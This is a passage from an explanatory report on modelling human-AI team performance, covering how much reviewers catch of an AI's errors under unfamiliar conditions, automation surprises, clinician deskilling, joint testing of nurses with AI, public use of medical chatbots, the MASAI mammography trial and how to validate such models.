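In every row of the rework table, cutting review time by 10% saves more hours than making the AI write twice as fast, if reviewers still catch as many errors. With 20% of the work sent back, for instance, the shorter reviews save 4.5 hours and the faster AI saves 3.4. A manager can use this result without knowing how much work reviewers will send back.

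## What happens in unfamiliar conditions

A model fitted to past work predicts future work only if the two are alike. When conditions change, some of the model's numbers become wrong, and which ones depends on what changed. The term "unfamiliar conditions" often covers four different changes, which the table illustrates with a hospital that uses an AI to read X-rays.

| Change | Example | What moves in the model |
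|---|---|---|
| New mix of known cases | A flu outbreak brings in more patients with pneumonia | The share of each type of case |
| Cases outside the AI's training | An AI trained on adults reads X-rays of children | The AI's error rate, the reliability of its confidence, the error correlation and the catch rate |
| Situations new to the person | A radiologist used to adults moves to a children's ward, whose AI learned from X-rays of children | The person's accuracy, the catch rate, the false override rate and the time needed to step in |
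| Failure or withdrawal of the AI | The AI starts mixing up patients' files, or its server goes down | The AI's error rate jumps, or the person has to work alone |

The changes can also coincide. A new disease, for instance, is unfamiliar to both the radiologist and the AI.

### Reweighting old results

If only the mix of cases changes, one can predict the team's new error rate by *reweighting*. This means multiplying its old error rate on each type of case by that type's new share of the work, then adding the results.

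Suppose an AI errs in 1% of routine cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones. Its supervisor catches 80% of the errors in routine cases but only 40% in unfamiliar ones. To keep the example simple, ignore false overrides. If 5% of the work is unfamiliar, the share of cases with an uncaught error is

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.79%

If unfamiliar cases rise to 20% of the work, it becomes

0.80 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.6 = 2.56%

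A model that correctly raises the AI's error rate but keeps the catch rate at 80% predicts only 0.96%. Using the supervisor's overall catch rate of about 59% from the old mix gives 1.9%, which is still too low. Reweighting gets the right answer because it keeps a separate catch rate for each type of case.

However, it needs enough old cases of each type. If 2% of the cases in a 1,000-case test are unfamiliar, the test contains only 20 unfamiliar cases, with about four AI errors among them. If the supervisor's true catch rate is 40%, there is a 31% chance that the supervisor catches none of the four errors or at least three, which would put the estimated rate at 0% or at least 75%.

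Reweighting also assumes that the rates for each type don't depend on the mix. The low prevalence effect described earlier suggests they might. In the example, the AI's overall error rate rises from about 2% to 4.8%, and a supervisor who sees more errors may become more watchful. The true figure could then be below 2.56%.

Reweighting fails for the other three changes because the rates themselves are different. If the old data contain no children, we can't calculate an error rate for children and multiply it by their new share.

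### Cases outside the AI's training

People could make up for an AI's weakness on unfamiliar cases if they noticed when the patterns it had learned no longer applied. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this with three tasks. Online workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what someone's profession was, based on a short biography.

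The AI was a simple linear classifier, trained in one task only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older and in the other only on longer biographies. Half of the test cases were younger defendants or shorter biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. One in six participants worked without AI, and the rest had various forms of AI assistance.

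| Task | Person alone, familiar to the AI | AI alone, familiar | Person alone, unfamiliar to the AI | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was usually smaller, but no form of help gave people a statistically significant advantage over the AI alone. Much of the narrowing came from the AI getting worse. In the release-terms task, its accuracy fell 13 percentage points, to close to the 50% expected from guessing.

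Unlike in the example above, the catch rate rose on release terms, where participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. On professions it changed little. But participants who never saw the AI's predictions showed the same drop in agreement on release terms, so people noticing that the AI was working in unfamiliar conditions can't fully explain it. The AI may have made different mistakes on young defendants, ones that people were less likely to share. Participants who had received help from the AI also agreed less often with its right predictions about young defendants, so their false override rate rose too.

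Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits that made the AI's accuracy drop most, so the size of the drop isn't typical. The change was also mild, since a younger defendant's file contains the same seven facts as an older one's. Still, a modeller can't assume that the catch rate falls or stays the same on unfamiliar cases. If the catch rate rose to 90% in the earlier example, uncaught errors would be 0.56% of cases, compared with 2.56% at 40%.

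### Situations new to the person

A person may be unfamiliar with the AI itself. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preparing people for a new AI teammate. Sixty participants, most of them regular video-game players, each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an AI. Each pair had to identify targets and then the targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of them. Beforehand, a third of the participants read a six-page description of the AI, a third practised with it for one round, and a third did neither. All then played four rounds of four minutes.

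The AI's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work of identifying weapons. Both prepared groups did this more than the unprepared group, especially in the first two rounds. By the last two, the unprepared group was moving towards the same strategy.

Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for those who read the description, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest. With only 20 people per group and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 100 points. The type of preparation did affect how people played. Many of those who had read the description left all the dangerous work to the AI, so they scored steadily but missed the bonus for finishing early. Those who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice.

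A model could therefore represent a new teammate as worse task allocation for the first few rounds, and preparation as a way to shorten that period. This AI followed fixed rules, so what people learned in one round was still true in the next. If a developer keeps updating an AI, people may have to relearn how it behaves. They also have to learn when it makes mistakes, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared the effects of different error patterns.

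### The first failure

People handle a failure worst the first time they see one. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48% of the first such events in an experiment and 29% of later ones. The miss rate fell from 50% to 23% for events outside the window but stayed at 41% for events inside the cockpit.

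Surprise may not explain the whole difference. Studies of first events more often used a display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit, and pilots with that display missed more of what happened outside. Also, many of the events were hazards rather than automation failures.

An average over many failures can hide the effect. If each pilot in a test faces ten events and misses them at these rates, the average miss rate is 31%, although pilots miss the first event 48% of the time. In real use, where failures are rare, the first may be the only one a person faces. Studying first failures also takes many participants, because each can be surprised only once.

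Wickens and colleagues tried to predict these miss rates with a model of where pilots look. A simulated eye moves from place to place in the cockpit twice a second. It is more likely to move to places that are conspicuous, nearby or important to the task, and to places where something is likely to happen. If the eye doesn't land on the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts a miss. The simulation is repeated 1,000 times for each condition to get a miss rate.

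A simplified calculation shows why expectation matters. The eye makes 15 stops in 7.5 seconds. If each stop has a 10% chance of landing on the right place, the pilot has a 0.9¹⁵ = 21% chance of missing the event. If low expectation halves the chance per stop to 5%, the chance of a miss rises to 46%.

Across six conditions, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the miss rates in the studies, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. But for events outside the window, the model predicted a first-event effect of about 10 points, while the observed effect was 27. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the extra display may have inflated the observed effect, or that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. The 7.5-second limit has no firm basis beyond its fit to earlier data.

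The National Academies committee advised modellers to build on work by Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens, who included rare failures in three software tools for designers. The tools cover an aircraft's flight management system, a robotic arm on a space station, and an astronaut who controls such an arm while monitoring a life-support system. All three include the model of noticing. In the robotic-arm tool, more automation makes the simulated operator look less often at the displays that would reveal a fault. The life-support tool also accounts for the automation's reliability, how conspicuous the failure is, and whether the automation gives wrong advice or none at all.

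*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes the experiment behind the robotic-arm tool. Participants moved the arm by hand, with a guidance line to follow, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. They practiced for hours and then completed six trials with perfect automation. In the seventh, wrong coordinates led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. More automation had improved routine performance. When it failed, people with the guidance line did little worse than those working by hand, but people with the autopilot did worse still.

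The tool's predictions correlated at 0.97 with how people handled the failure, but there were only three conditions, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that high about 8% of the time. The life-support tool's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the time to detect a fault and at 0.88 with the time to repair it, also over a handful of conditions. These results support the predicted ranking of designs more than the predicted size of the differences between them.

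Better displays may reduce the harm from an automated aid's first failure without removing the automation. Wickens also reports on 48 people with air-traffic experience who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them check the advice. Participants with the display resolved far more of these conflicts than those without it, and did slightly better in routine work.

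### When the AI is taken away

If the AI is withdrawn, the team's accuracy becomes the person's standalone accuracy. Accuracy measured before the AI was introduced may overestimate this if people have lost skill since then.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found signs of such a loss among 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations done without AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 such examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season, rather than the AI, could explain the drop.

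A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar AI. They counted the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
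|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate looks higher afterwards than before, but the difference almost disappears after adjustment for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

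The trial can't rule out a moderate loss for the experienced doctors, since the lower end of its interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian interval overlaps the Polish one at that end, but it doesn't include the Polish study's central estimate. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish doctors worked without AI during a period when their centres used it routinely, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who expect to have the AI back for the next patient may be less careful without it, but neither study tested this.

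A hospital planning for an outage should therefore model more than one case. It could assume the doctors' old accuracy in the optimistic case and a drop like the Polish one in the pessimistic case, then replace both assumptions with its own measurements.

### The over-promise rate

People also carry expectations from routine work into conditions where the AI can't meet them. The National Academies committee proposed measuring this mismatch with an *over-promise rate*:

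over-promise rate = situations in which the AI falls short of expectations / all relevant situations in which it takes part

The committee compared an analogue watch with a smartwatch. The analogue watch does much less, but people trust it because it does the one thing they expect of it.

In the running example, with 20% unfamiliar cases, the AI errs in 4.8% of all cases. If users expect it to be right every time, the over-promise rate is also 4.8%. If the developer persuades them to expect nothing from it on unfamiliar cases, only errors on routine cases count and the rate falls to 0.8%, although the AI has not changed.

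The committee intended this, since it wanted developers to lower inflated expectations as well as improve their systems. But the rate can't replace a measure of performance, because an AI that nobody expects anything of would score a perfect zero. Trivial and dangerous disappointments also count equally. The definition covers both the number and the "variety" of situations without explaining how to combine them, so two evaluators could get different rates from the same records. To measure the rate, evaluators have to record what users expect before those users see how the AI performs. The committee offered the rate as a goal for research and gave no measured values.

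### Modelling what nobody has seen

One objection to all of these models is that nobody can estimate the catch rate for a situation that has never occurred, and using a guess in a formula doesn't make it evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. If the models predict poorly in real versions of known situations, they should do worse in new ones. The National Academies report acknowledges that the military tasks it has in mind often can't be practised under realistic conditions.

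Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, write that researchers can approach novel situations using relevant past experience and computational models, provided they test the models against data. This is reasonable when familiar parts combine in a new way, such as a known alarm during an unusually busy shift, but it doesn't help when the parts themselves are unknown.

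Even then, a model can bound the rate of uncaught errors. In the worst case, the AI is wrong in every unfamiliar case and the supervisor catches none of the errors. If at most 2% of cases are unfamiliar, uncaught errors in the running example can't exceed 2.2% of all cases, provided that the routine rates hold for the rest. If 20% are unfamiliar, the limit is 20.2%, which is too high to be useful. The bound also depends on the share of unfamiliar cases, which may be unknown. An organisation can make the bound more reliable by screening for unusual cases and sending them elsewhere, but only to the extent that the screening works.

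One can also use the calculation to find how many errors the supervisor must catch to meet a target. For uncaught errors to stay below 1% when a fifth of the work is unfamiliar, the supervisor would have to catch at least 79% of the AI's errors on unfamiliar cases. Even without an exact forecast, this is doubtful if supervisors caught 40% in the nearest available test.

Stress tests provide this evidence by deliberately creating bad conditions. The robotic-arm experiment, for example, gave the autopilot wrong coordinates and disabled the warning. One failed test is enough to refute the claim that operators will always notice a fault. Passing is weaker evidence because a test covers only the faults that someone thought of, and neither result shows how often such faults will occur. The next section covers Joint Activity Testing, a method for testing people and AI together.

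Simulations can serve the same purpose for systems that don't exist yet. Wickens and colleagues applied their model of noticing to a proposed procedure in which pilots would monitor a traffic display and keep their own distance from other aircraft. The model predicted that a pilot flying alone would miss 52% of very surprising events outside the window, and 83% while also dealing with an engine failure. If the second figure is too high by 14 points, the largest error in the earlier comparison, the pilot would still miss 69%. That is enough reason not to rely on one pilot to notice such events, even though the model can't predict the exact miss rate.

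## Testing the whole team

The basic experiment on a human-AI team compares the person working alone, the AI working alone, and the two working together, all on the same cases. If the team had easier cases than the person alone, its higher score might be due to the cases rather than the AI. The experimenter also randomly assigns who gets the AI's help, or which cases each person handles with it, so that differences in skill and difficulty even out on average.

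Each comparison answers a different question, and some questions need extra conditions:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Team and person alone | The effect of giving the person the AI |
| Team and AI alone | The effect of adding the person to the AI |
| Person who looks twice without AI and person who looks once | The effect of a second look |
| Team that judges before seeing the AI's answer and team that sees it at once | The effect of asking for a first judgement |

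Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's answer lets the experimenter count reliance patterns, but it can also change how they work. Someone who has written down "no fracture" has already studied the X-ray unaided and may want to defend that answer, whereas someone who sees the AI's answer at once may only check whether it looks plausible.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases. People who see its answer at once catch 50% of its errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct answers, so the team's error rate is 14%. If judging the case before seeing the answer raises the catch rate to 70% and the false override rate to 12%, the team's error rate becomes 15.6%. If people at work see the answer at once, an experiment that asks for first judgements would overstate how well they catch errors and understate how well the team does overall. The size and direction of the effect vary.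 The knee-MRI radiologists described earlier scored higher when they saw the AI's answer first, while the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* showed no clear difference. The safest design tests the order people will use at work and asks only a randomly chosen group for first judgements.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer from people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial did not see the AI's results. This lets researchers compare several arrangements on the same patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). However, researchers cannot learn how radiologists respond to the AI's answer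 if it is hidden from them.

### Sampling people and cases

If 20 doctors each read the same 50 scans, the experiment produces 1,000 readings, but these provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent readings would. This is because a doctor who is good at using the AI will tend to improve on many scans, and a scan with a misleading AI output will tend to mislead many doctors. To draw conclusions about other doctors and scans, researchers need enough of both. Radiologists call a study in which multiple doctors read multiple scans a *multi-reader, multi-case* design.

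Let *sP* be the standard deviation of the AI's benefit across people, *sC* its standard deviation across cases, and *sE* the remaining variation, which is peculiar to one person's reading of one case. With *n* people who all read the same *m* cases,

variance of the average benefit = *sP*²/*n* + *sC*²/*m* + *sE*²/(*nm*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured benefit and the true one. Suppose the three standard deviations are 5, 30 and 40 percentage points. With 20 doctors and 50 scans, the standard error is 4.6 points. Doubling the number of doctors lowers it only to 4.4, but doubling the number of scans lowers it to 3.3. An analyst who treated the 1,000 readings as independent would get 1.6 and wrongly call a benefit of 5 points statistically significant.

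Differences between cases matter more than differences between people in this example because everyone who reads a scan sees the same AI output. If people write their own questions to a language model, differences between people may matter more.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study that compared radiologists working with and without an AI. With the AI, they found 86% of cancers, up from 83%, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy women, up from 77%. Reading took about as long either way.

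Even a well-sampled study can underestimate how well people work alone. *ESR Essentials* also describes a review in which AI clearly outscored human readers in studies of this kind, but only matched them when compared with their readings from routine screening. One possible reason is that test sets often contain far more cancers than normal screening, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answer. If a study underestimates how well people do alone, it may exaggerate how much the AI helps.

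### Joint Activity Testing

The average benefit also depends on how often the AI is right in the test. *Joint Activity Testing* measures how people perform as the AI's output goes from accurate to misleading. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed the method at Ohio State University in 2020. They published their largest experiment in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

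In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care patients. A display showed each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and participants rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the patient's chance of needing emergency care, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

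*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

Performance can decline by more than 100% because it is measured by how much more concern people show for emergencies than for other patients. Suppose that without AI, people rate their concern 3 points higher on average for emergencies. A 60% improvement widens this gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline makes it −0.6, meaning people worry slightly more about the patients who are safe.

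Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the display. A less prominent prediction might therefore have done less harm.

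Nurses often followed the AI's misleading predictions for patients they assessed easily without it. Morey and colleagues conclude from further analysis that participants didn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would have missed this problem and suggested a promising team, because the AI struggled with some patients whom nurses found easy to assess.

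An average can hide this. If an AI gave the most accurate kind of prediction for nine in ten patients and the most misleading kind for the rest, the midpoints of the reported ranges imply an average improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this average wouldn't know that its nurses could no longer assess a tenth of its patients.

A curve of team performance against AI performance also helps predict what happens when the AI gets better or worse. Imagine two displays for the same AI, tested with people who are right 82% of the time without it:

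| AI's performance on the case | Share of cases | Team accuracy, display 1 | Team accuracy, display 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Mediocre | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| Poor | 5% | 40% | 76% |
| All cases | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The two teams' averages are equal. But if conditions change so that the AI is strong on 50% of cases, mediocre on 30% and poor on 20%, the first team's accuracy falls to 79.5% and the second's to 86.4%. The first team would then do better without the AI. Like the reweighting in the previous section, this calculation assumes that people respond to each kind of output as they did before.

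The experiment had 462 participants but only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions must come from very few cases, and *sC*²/*m* in the formula above may be large. We would probably have learned more from another ten patients than from another 400 students. Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show how experienced staff differ from students. The evidence that bad predictions can do great harm is strong, but 96% and 120% are poor estimates of the harm in another hospital.

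Morey and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow, expensive and hard to do without expertise, and they are developing software to make it easier. They also warn against fixing only the failures that a test uncovers, since no test finds them all. They would rather designers helped people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

### Medical advice for the public

The nurses received the AI's predictions without asking, but members of the public who consult a language model must first describe the problem, which adds another way for the team to fail. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain.

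Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants each received up to two scenarios and had to choose a response and name the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website.

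When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models therefore did not improve people's performance on either measure.

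The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

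Users also lost information between the conversation and their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of these were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

In the "AI alone" condition, the AI received a description written by doctors. A patient at home can't provide one, so the AI can't replace the patient. The gap between 95% and 34% measures how much improving communication could help. Deciding whether people should use the models requires comparing those who use them with the control group.

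These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether stronger models would help users more or only widen the gap. The GPT-5.4 trial in the first section suggests that newer models can help, at least when users are physicians.

Existing tests of medical knowledge would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Across scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

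### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Recruiting 1,298 people is expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues also tested this approach, in 300 conversations. They told a model to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult the same three AI systems.

The simulated patients did too well, choosing the right response in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied too little. Bean and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the combinations the simulated patients chose the right response either every time or never.

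A simulation that is always too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by regressing real users' scores on simulated users' scores. For choosing a response, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated users scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative.

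The slopes for choosing a response make the simulation look slightly worse than it was. If simulated scores are nearly all 0% or 100% and real scores run from 20% to 70%, even a simulation that perfectly separated hard scenarios from easy ones couldn't have a slope above 0.5. The slopes are also imprecise, because there are only ten scenarios per model. The simulation's poor results for naming conditions are harder to explain this way.

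Tests with simulated users can still reveal faults. If a simulated patient describes a stroke clearly and the AI recommends rest, the developer has found an error without recruiting anyone. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the AI will work well with real patients, who may leave out an important symptom.

To estimate how well real users will do, researchers can combine a large simulation with a small human study. They run the simulation on many cases, test people on a random sample of those cases, and correct the simulated average by the difference they find. Khosravi and Huo's method, described in the first section, uses a similar correction. How much the simulation helps depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results across cases. With a large enough simulation and the best weighting,

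equivalent number of human-tested cases = actual number / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.9, testing people on 100 cases with a simulation is as informative as testing them on about 526 without one. If ρ is 0.3, it is as informative as testing them on about 110, so the simulation may not be worth the effort. The correlation has to be estimated from data on real people, and it may change with a new AI or a new group of users.

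### A trial with patient outcomes

A correct answer in a test matters to patients only if it improves their later outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured such outcomes in routine breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women.

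In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the AI group, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.76 per 1,000 women in the control group and 1.55 in the AI group.

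The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that the AI arrangement would count as *non-inferior*, or not unacceptably worse, if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The trial narrowly met this standard, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are also consistent with no difference or an increase of up to 18%. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* presented the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* described it as non-significant.

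The AI arrangement had clearer benefits on other measures. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the number of readings fell by 44%. Gommers and colleagues found that *sensitivity*, here the share of known cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, about 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

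The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had more cancers in total. According to The Telegraph India, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and another 82 and 93 appeared later as interval cancers. Screening thus found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 extra cancers might have surfaced after more than two years, or might never have caused harm, and some of the difference could be chance. Without those 65, the AI group's sensitivity would be 273/355 = 77%. The European panel considers the extra detections a real benefit because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This makes it less likely that they were harmless, but only longer follow-up can show whether finding them early saved lives.

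MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. It had no group with AI alone, so it can't show synergy. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the women from the effect of marking suspicious areas. These omissions are reasonable if the aim is to help a hospital choose between the two programmes. A larger concern is that the results may not apply elsewhere. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, mostly with experienced radiologists (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, The Straits Times).

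### Testing a model of a team

A model of team performance is meant to predict results for teams other than the one measured in a trial. To test it, researchers should write down its predictions before they collect the data. They should specify the people, the cases, the AI version, the performance measure, a range for the result, and what result would count against the model. Otherwise they can adjust the model afterwards until it fits. The telephone study described earlier passed this kind of test because the researchers made their surprising prediction before the field trial. *Five Degrees of Separation* measured one of the inputs to its reliance formula in the same teams whose accuracy the formula was meant to predict, so the formula has not passed this kind of test.

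The test also needs people, cases and AI systems that played no part in fitting the model. Researchers should therefore set aside all the readings by some doctors, all the readings of some scans, and all the results from some AI systems. If they set aside a random fifth of the readings instead, the same doctors and scans will appear in both parts of the data, and the model can do well by learning which doctors are skilled and which scans are difficult. If they have data from only one AI system, they can't test how well the model will predict results with another, however many readings they have.

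Reporting guidelines for medical AI already include some of these requirements. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* explains that guidelines for prediction models emphasise calibration and tests on outside data, while those for trials emphasise recording the AI's version and how people used it. The review also warns that a simple measure can make a harmful change look safe. For instance, if an AI leads doctors to prescribe less, some patients may be going without treatment they need.

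To be worth using, a model should also beat simple rules that require no theory. One such rule predicts that a team's accuracy will be halfway between the person's and the AI's. For the seven clinical studies tabulated earlier, this rule is off by 3.2 percentage points on average. For the knee-MRI team, whose actual accuracy was 77%, it predicts 78%, while the formula in *Five Degrees of Separation* predicts 70%.

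But the halfway rule can never predict synergy, so it is wrong about the three teams that had it. A hospital deciding whether to keep both the doctor and the AI needs a model that predicts the difference in performance between the team and its better member. Researchers should therefore test a model on the quantity that will guide the decision, even if another is easier to predict.

Finally, evaluators should check the model's stated uncertainty. If it gives a 90% range for each of 20 new teams, about 18 of the results should fall inside their ranges. If the ranges are accurate and the teams are independent, there is about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer will. Finding 16 inside would not be unusual, so a test on 20 teams can reveal only serious overconfidence.

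A model can pass this check by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The *interval score* discourages that. For a 90% range it is

interval score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better. If the team reaches 80% accuracy, a prediction of 70% to 90% scores 20 and a prediction of 76% to 82% scores 6. If the team instead reaches 84%, the wide range still scores 20, but the narrow one scores 6 + 20 × 2 = 46, which is its width plus 20 for each percentage point by which it missed. Averaged over many teams, the score rewards a model's precision only when that precision is justified.

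### When the AI changes

A developer may replace an AI before researchers have finished testing it. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year when the final results appeared.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of an AI model on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. Each version gives an examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

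| Examinations | Given the top score by version 1.7 | Given the top score by version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

Version 2.1 was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had found without it. It was no better at flagging the interval cancers, where a team has the most room to improve on its radiologists. It also gave the top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had wrongly recalled, so it might reinforce some of their mistakes. Larsen and colleagues didn't test how radiologists respond to the new scores, so the comparison can't show whether a team using version 2.1 would find more cancers.

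Two versions with similar totals can also score individual cases differently. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 received the top score only from the new version and 24 only from the old one.

Some of the old evidence is still useful after an update. The AI's measured standalone accuracy is out of date at once, but developers can easily measure it again by running the new version on stored cases. How people respond to good and bad advice may change more slowly. In the example with two displays, suppose an update makes the AI strong on 90% of cases, mediocre on 8% and poor on 2%. The old curves then predict an accuracy of 92.7% with the first display and 91.0% with the second.

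A small study with the new version can test this prediction. If people using the first display reach only 85%, the curve has changed, perhaps because the remaining errors are harder to spot or because people have stopped checking. Researchers can save effort by testing mainly cases where the two versions differ. They should also include some where both versions agree, since people may now treat the same advice differently. They should then weight the results by how common each kind of case is at work.

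## Evidence that a team is safe

Organisations often argue that an AI system is safe because a person checks its output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a record of human review may be poor evidence that the organisation could detect or stop a harmful decision. The organisations' argument has four premises, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence |
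|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the error | The share of known AI errors that reviewers flag in ordinary work | A log showing that someone opened every case |
| The reviewer has time | The time needed to finish a correction, compared with the time until harm occurs | The average review time, most of it spent on correct outputs |
| The reviewer has the skill and authority to correct it | The share of flagged errors that reviewers put right, even when this delays the work | A job title, a training certificate or a stop button |
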